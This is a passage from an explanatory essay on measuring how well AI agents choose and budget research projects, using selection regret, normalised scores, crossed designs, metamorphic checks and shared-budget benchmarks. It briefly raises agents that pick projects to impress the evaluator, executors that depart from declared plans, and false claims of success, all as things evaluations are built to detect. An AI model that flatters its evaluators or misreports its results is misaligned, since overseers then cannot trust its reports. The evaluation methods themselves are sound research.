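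Expert ratings are cheaper still, but they can change a lot once someone carries out the idea. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent an average of about 103 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. Before the work, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The final difference could be due to chance, but the larger drop for the AI ideas (2.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas) probably isn't.

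To interpret the agent's result, the evaluator compares it with random choice and with the best project on the menu. People should also choose from the same menu, with the same files and deadline. If skilled people do only slightly better than chance, the menu and files may not contain enough information for anyone to choose well.

### Selection regret and a normalised score

Selection regret, the best project's value minus the chosen one's, is in the same units as the projects' value. A normalised score makes it possible to average over menus with different units:

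normalised score = (chosen − average) ÷ (best − average)

Here "average" is the mean value of all the projects on the menu, which is what an agent choosing at random would get on average. A score of 1 means the agent chose the best project, 0 means its choice was worth exactly the average, and a negative score means it was worth less.

Suppose a strong executor, the person or agent that does the work, would produce 10, 40, 25 and 5 units of value from four projects. Choosing at random would yield 20 on average. An agent that chooses the third project has a regret of 40 − 25 = 15 and a score of (25 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.25, which means it gained a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice. Choosing the first project would score −0.5, and choosing the fourth would score −0.75.

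Counting how often an agent picks the best project does not measure the size of its errors. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes this point about choosing between two medical treatments, where regret is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the harm from doing so. In the project example, an agent that picks the second project 80% of the time and the third otherwise has an average regret of 0.2 × 15 = 3. An agent that picks the second 90% of the time and the fourth otherwise is right more often, but its average regret is higher, at 0.1 × 35 = 3.5.

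The normalised score can mislead when the projects are nearly equal in value. If they are worth 20, 20, 20 and 21, choosing one of the first three loses only one unit but scores −0.33. An evaluator should therefore report the regret as well.

Measured regret tends to be too high, because the best measured result is usually partly due to luck. If all four projects were really worth 20 and the measurements had a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the four results would average about 25. Any choice would then appear to lose about 5 units, even though the projects were equally good. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, compares the version of the work that an agent left for grading with the best version it had submitted during the run. The average regret was 0.018, but for concrete and computer-aided design tasks most of the regret was noise in the grading, and only about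 0.003 remained after correcting for it. To reduce this bias, an evaluator can carry out each project several times, use some of the runs to identify the best project, and use the rest to estimate its value.

Wang, Liu and colleagues' results provide examples of such scores. For each menu of 16 experiments, a program picked the three with the highest predictions, and the value of the choice was the gain from the best of the three. In the setting with 13 models, Claude Opus 5's regret was 21% of the regret from random selection when it saw no earlier experiments and 5% when it saw some, which correspond to normalised scores of 0.79 and 0.95. For experiments on training a model to write code, the scores were 0.47 without earlier experiments and 0.80 with them.

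Opus 5 can therefore be very good at choosing experiments when it has relevant history and the aim is to improve one number. But each result came from a single run, so some of the experiments recorded as best may have ranked there by luck. The program also turned the predictions into choices, so the study doesn't show which experiments Opus 5 would have started by itself.

### Separating the choice from the work

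Now suppose a weak executor would produce 8, 10, 18 and 5 units from the same four projects. The average is 10.25 and the best is 18, so choosing the third project scores 1 instead of 0.25. The second project may need skills that the weak executor lacks.

This makes it hard to compare agents that carry out their own choices. Suppose agent A is the strong executor and chooses the second project, while agent B is the weak one and chooses the third. A produces 40 units and B produces 18, so A seems to have much better judgement. In fact each chose the best project for itself. The evaluator can discover this with a crossed design, in which several executors carry out each selector's choices:

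| | Strong executor | Weak executor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's choice (second project) | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| B's choice (third project) | 25 | 18 | 21.5 |
| Average | 32.5 | 14 | |

Changing the executor makes an average difference of 18.5 units, while changing the selector makes a difference of 3.5. The better choice also depends on the executor.

Whether an agent should get credit for choosing work that suits it depends on what the test is for. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) discusses the same issue for models and scaffolds. A good fit between the two is useful information when choosing a complete system but a source of error when ranking models alone. Likewise, a company that wants an agent to choose projects and carry them out should value one that allows for its own weaknesses. To compare judgement alone, the evaluator should tell every selector who will do the work and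 average the results over several executors. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a similar design, varying models and scaffolds independently on a fixed set of tasks.

A crossed design works only if the executors do the projects that the selectors chose. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that a general-purpose executor does not necessarily follow the structure of a plan it receives. If a strong executor replaces a bad project with a better one, the selector gets credit for the improvement. Si and colleagues guarded against this by having researchers list every change they wanted to make and allowing only changes that left the core idea intact. Reviewers then rated how faithful each project was to its idea, and projects based on AI and human ideas scored about the same. But only one researcher carried out each idea, so a poor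 result for any single idea could be the researcher's fault.

### Checks that need no answer key

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a program's answers to related questions. Such rules can test a system's judgement of projects without anyone carrying them out. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If every road runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination must not change the distance.

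An evaluator can apply the same idea to a menu of goals:

| Change to the menu | What a sensible agent does |
|---|---|
| List the projects in a different order | Chooses the same project |
| Add a worthless project | Chooses the same project |
| Raise the cost of the chosen project | Moves to another once the extra cost is large enough |
| Raise the cost of a rejected project | Doesn't switch to that project |
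| Report that somebody has already solved the chosen project | Chooses another, unless it has reason to doubt the report |

In the example with the strong executor, the second project is worth 15 units more than the next best. The agent should keep choosing it if its cost rises by 10 units and drop it if the cost rises by 20. If nobody knows the projects' values, the evaluator can still raise the cost in steps. The agent should drop the project at some point and not return to it as the cost keeps rising.

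The evaluator has to compare the projects the AI chooses, not its explanations. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) similarly expects an agent given two equivalent descriptions of a task to leave the system in the same final state, whatever it writes along the way.

Random variation can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent chooses the second project 70% of the time and the third 30% of the time, whatever the order. Two runs will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time even if the menu stays the same. The evaluator should therefore also repeat the unchanged menu, and treat reordering as the cause only if it produces more switches than repetition does. Recording each option's position also helps, because some models favour the top of the list, as Molinaro and colleagues found in the alchemy game.

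The added project should also be clearly worthless, unlike the others, and uninformative about them. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tests the principle that adding an option should not change the odds between the others, and notes that even people violate it. In a well-known example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the town adds an identical blue bus, half may still drive while a quarter take each bus. The odds of driving rather than taking the red bus have then doubled, although nobody has made a mistake. An added project can also give the agent a good reason to change its choice. For example, if its description mentions a faulty dataset, the agent might avoid another project that uses the same data.

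*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a tester can apply one such relation to any number of automatically generated cases without labelling any of them. But passing every check is weak evidence of judgement. An agent that always picked the cheapest unsolved project would pass all five checks, as long as the worthless project wasn't the cheapest. If the cheapest project in the example were the fourth, this agent would score −0.75.

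### One budget for several projects

In the test so far, the agent chooses only once. In real work, it would also have to decide when to leave one project for another. An evaluator can test both decisions by giving the agent several projects that share one budget.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests whether models can plan such a budget. A model receives about 30 questions in a subject such as mathematics or programming, and half the tokens it used to answer them all in an earlier run. Before answering any, it decides which to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. A program scores the plan using the model's earlier answers and their token counts, on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches the best possible selection.

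Across 30 configurations of 20 models, the average score was 0.10 when the token limits for individual questions were only advisory. It fell to −0.60 when a question counted only if the model had allotted it enough tokens. The second score is harsh because the random orders used for comparison never had to predict token use. But allotting each chosen question 20% more tokens than its recorded use closed 89% of the gap between the two scores, so poor estimates of how much work each question needed explain most of the gap.

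*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets models adjust as they work. Each model gets six problems and one shared budget, set at 20% or 80% of what it would naturally use, and decides when to continue, switch or stop. The paper also runs each problem alone at several budgets, five times each, and calculates the best way to divide the shared budget based on what that model solved in those runs.

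None of the six main models beat this benchmark on average in any of the 72 comparisons, and only one result equalled it, from Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics with tools. In programming without tools and with the tighter budget, the same model solved 0.60 problems per set, while the best division would have solved 1.88. Some of the gap reflects hindsight and luck, because the best division is calculated from results that the model could not have known in advance. But with the looser budget and no tools, an equal split would have done better than the decisions of at least three of the six models.

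The reasons for the losses changed with the budget. When models had tools and a tight budget, four of the six most often missed a solvable problem because they had used the budget on other problems. With a larger budget, four of the six most often stopped after partial progress on a problem that they had solved when it was the only one they were given.

Both tests give every problem one point. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta did this because a problem worth more points might look harder. The tests therefore show whether a model can judge which problems it can solve and how much work they need, but not whether it can judge which are worth solving. They also don't vary the harm from a wrong answer.

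A fuller test would state a different value and different stakes for each task. Suppose an agent has eight hours. A payroll tool takes four hours to write and is worth 30 units, but has a 20% chance of containing a defect. Each check takes two hours and has a 50% chance of finding a defect if there is one, and repairs take no time. A search tool also takes four hours to write, is worth 6 units, and would do no harm if it went wrong. After writing the payroll tool, the agent can either check it twice or declare it done and write the search tool.

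| Harm from a payroll defect | Value with two checks | Value with the search tool instead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 − 0.05 × 15 = 29.25 | 30 − 0.2 × 15 + 6 = 33 |
| 200 | 30 − 0.05 × 200 = 20 | 30 − 0.2 × 200 + 6 = −4 |

The two checks reduce the chance of shipping a defect from 20% to 5%. They are worth more than the search tool only if a defect would do more than 40 units of harm. An agent that always checks twice loses 3.75 units in the low-stakes version, and one that never checks loses 24 in the high-stakes version. Running both versions shows whether the agent takes the stakes into account or just follows a habit. The test applies the usual stopping rule, but the other project now determines what the agent gives up by doing more work, instead of a figure the evaluator made up.

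The evaluator should also include a project that can't succeed within the budget, to see when the agent gives up on it. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta did something similar by mixing unanswerable questions into the list. On average, ten models left out 26% of these questions when they planned without extended reasoning and 47% when they planned with it. At the end, the agent should label each project as finished, abandoned or not attempted, so the evaluator can tell an admitted failure from a false claim of success.

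To score these decisions, the evaluator needs separate runs of each project at several budgets, as in *R³-Bench*. Saved copies of the work aren't enough, because stopping one project frees hours for another, and the copies don't show what the agent would have done with those hours. Yang and colleagues could calculate the effect of an early stop because it ended the run. Even separate runs give only approximate results if work on one project teaches the agent something useful for another.

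### What could make the results misleading

A menu of projects can reveal which ones succeeded if the person writing it already knows, because they may describe those projects in more detail or list them first. Wang, Liu and colleagues told models not to infer anything from names, order or omissions, but a model may not follow such an instruction. It is safer to write the descriptions before anyone knows the results, and to test a simple program that chooses projects using only the length and position of their descriptions. If that program scores 0.2, an agent's score of 0.25 is weak evidence of judgement.

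Simple methods can do well even without a leak. In one part of Wang, Liu and colleagues' study, a program looked up the most similar past experiments from the same setting. In all five settings tested, it had lower regret than Opus 5 did when it had no history. When Opus 5 was given the same history, it beat the program in four of the five. When the past experiments came from other settings, the program did worse on average than Opus 5 with no history.

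An agent may also choose what it thinks the evaluator would admire, such as the most ambitious project. Stating what the project should achieve reduces this problem, and offering the same projects with two different purposes helps to detect it. If one project saves users the most time this month and another makes the library easiest to maintain, the agent's choice should change with the purpose. The evaluator can also present the choice during ordinary work, without asking the agent to choose. For example, an agent fixing a small crash might come across a more serious fault. If it picks the serious fault only when asked, it has the ability to choose well but lacks the propensity to do so unprompted.

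Too few decisions will make the score imprecise, as with small sets of expert preferences. If an agent chose at random from menus like the strong executor's, its scores on individual menus would have a standard deviation of 0.68. With ten menus, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.42, too wide to distinguish a score of 0.25 from chance. A margin of 0.1 would require about 180 menus, or 720 projects. Giving two agents the same menus makes the comparison more precise, because neither gets an easier set.

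Adding menus reduces only some kinds of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) repeats each measurement three times because, with only one of each, an evaluator can't tell how much of the variation is noise. Adding menus also doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a language-model judge's preference for one agent's style, so the evaluator needs several different judges or a result that doesn't depend on a judge.

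The time and money needed to carry out the projects limit which goals a test can cover. Researchers in Si and colleagues' study needed 103 hours for each idea, and at that rate 720 projects would take about 74,000 hours of skilled work. If agents could complete smaller projects for $10 each, the total would be $7,200, or $43,200 if three executors each carried out every project twice. The first tests will therefore probably use small software repairs and short experiments, which show little about how well an agent would choose a project lasting several years.

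Even small projects can take time to show their value. A repair might look excellent at first and cause problems at the next release. The evaluator can record the agent's choices now and value the projects again after a month and after a year. If the later values rank the projects differently, the agent's early score rewarded the wrong choices.
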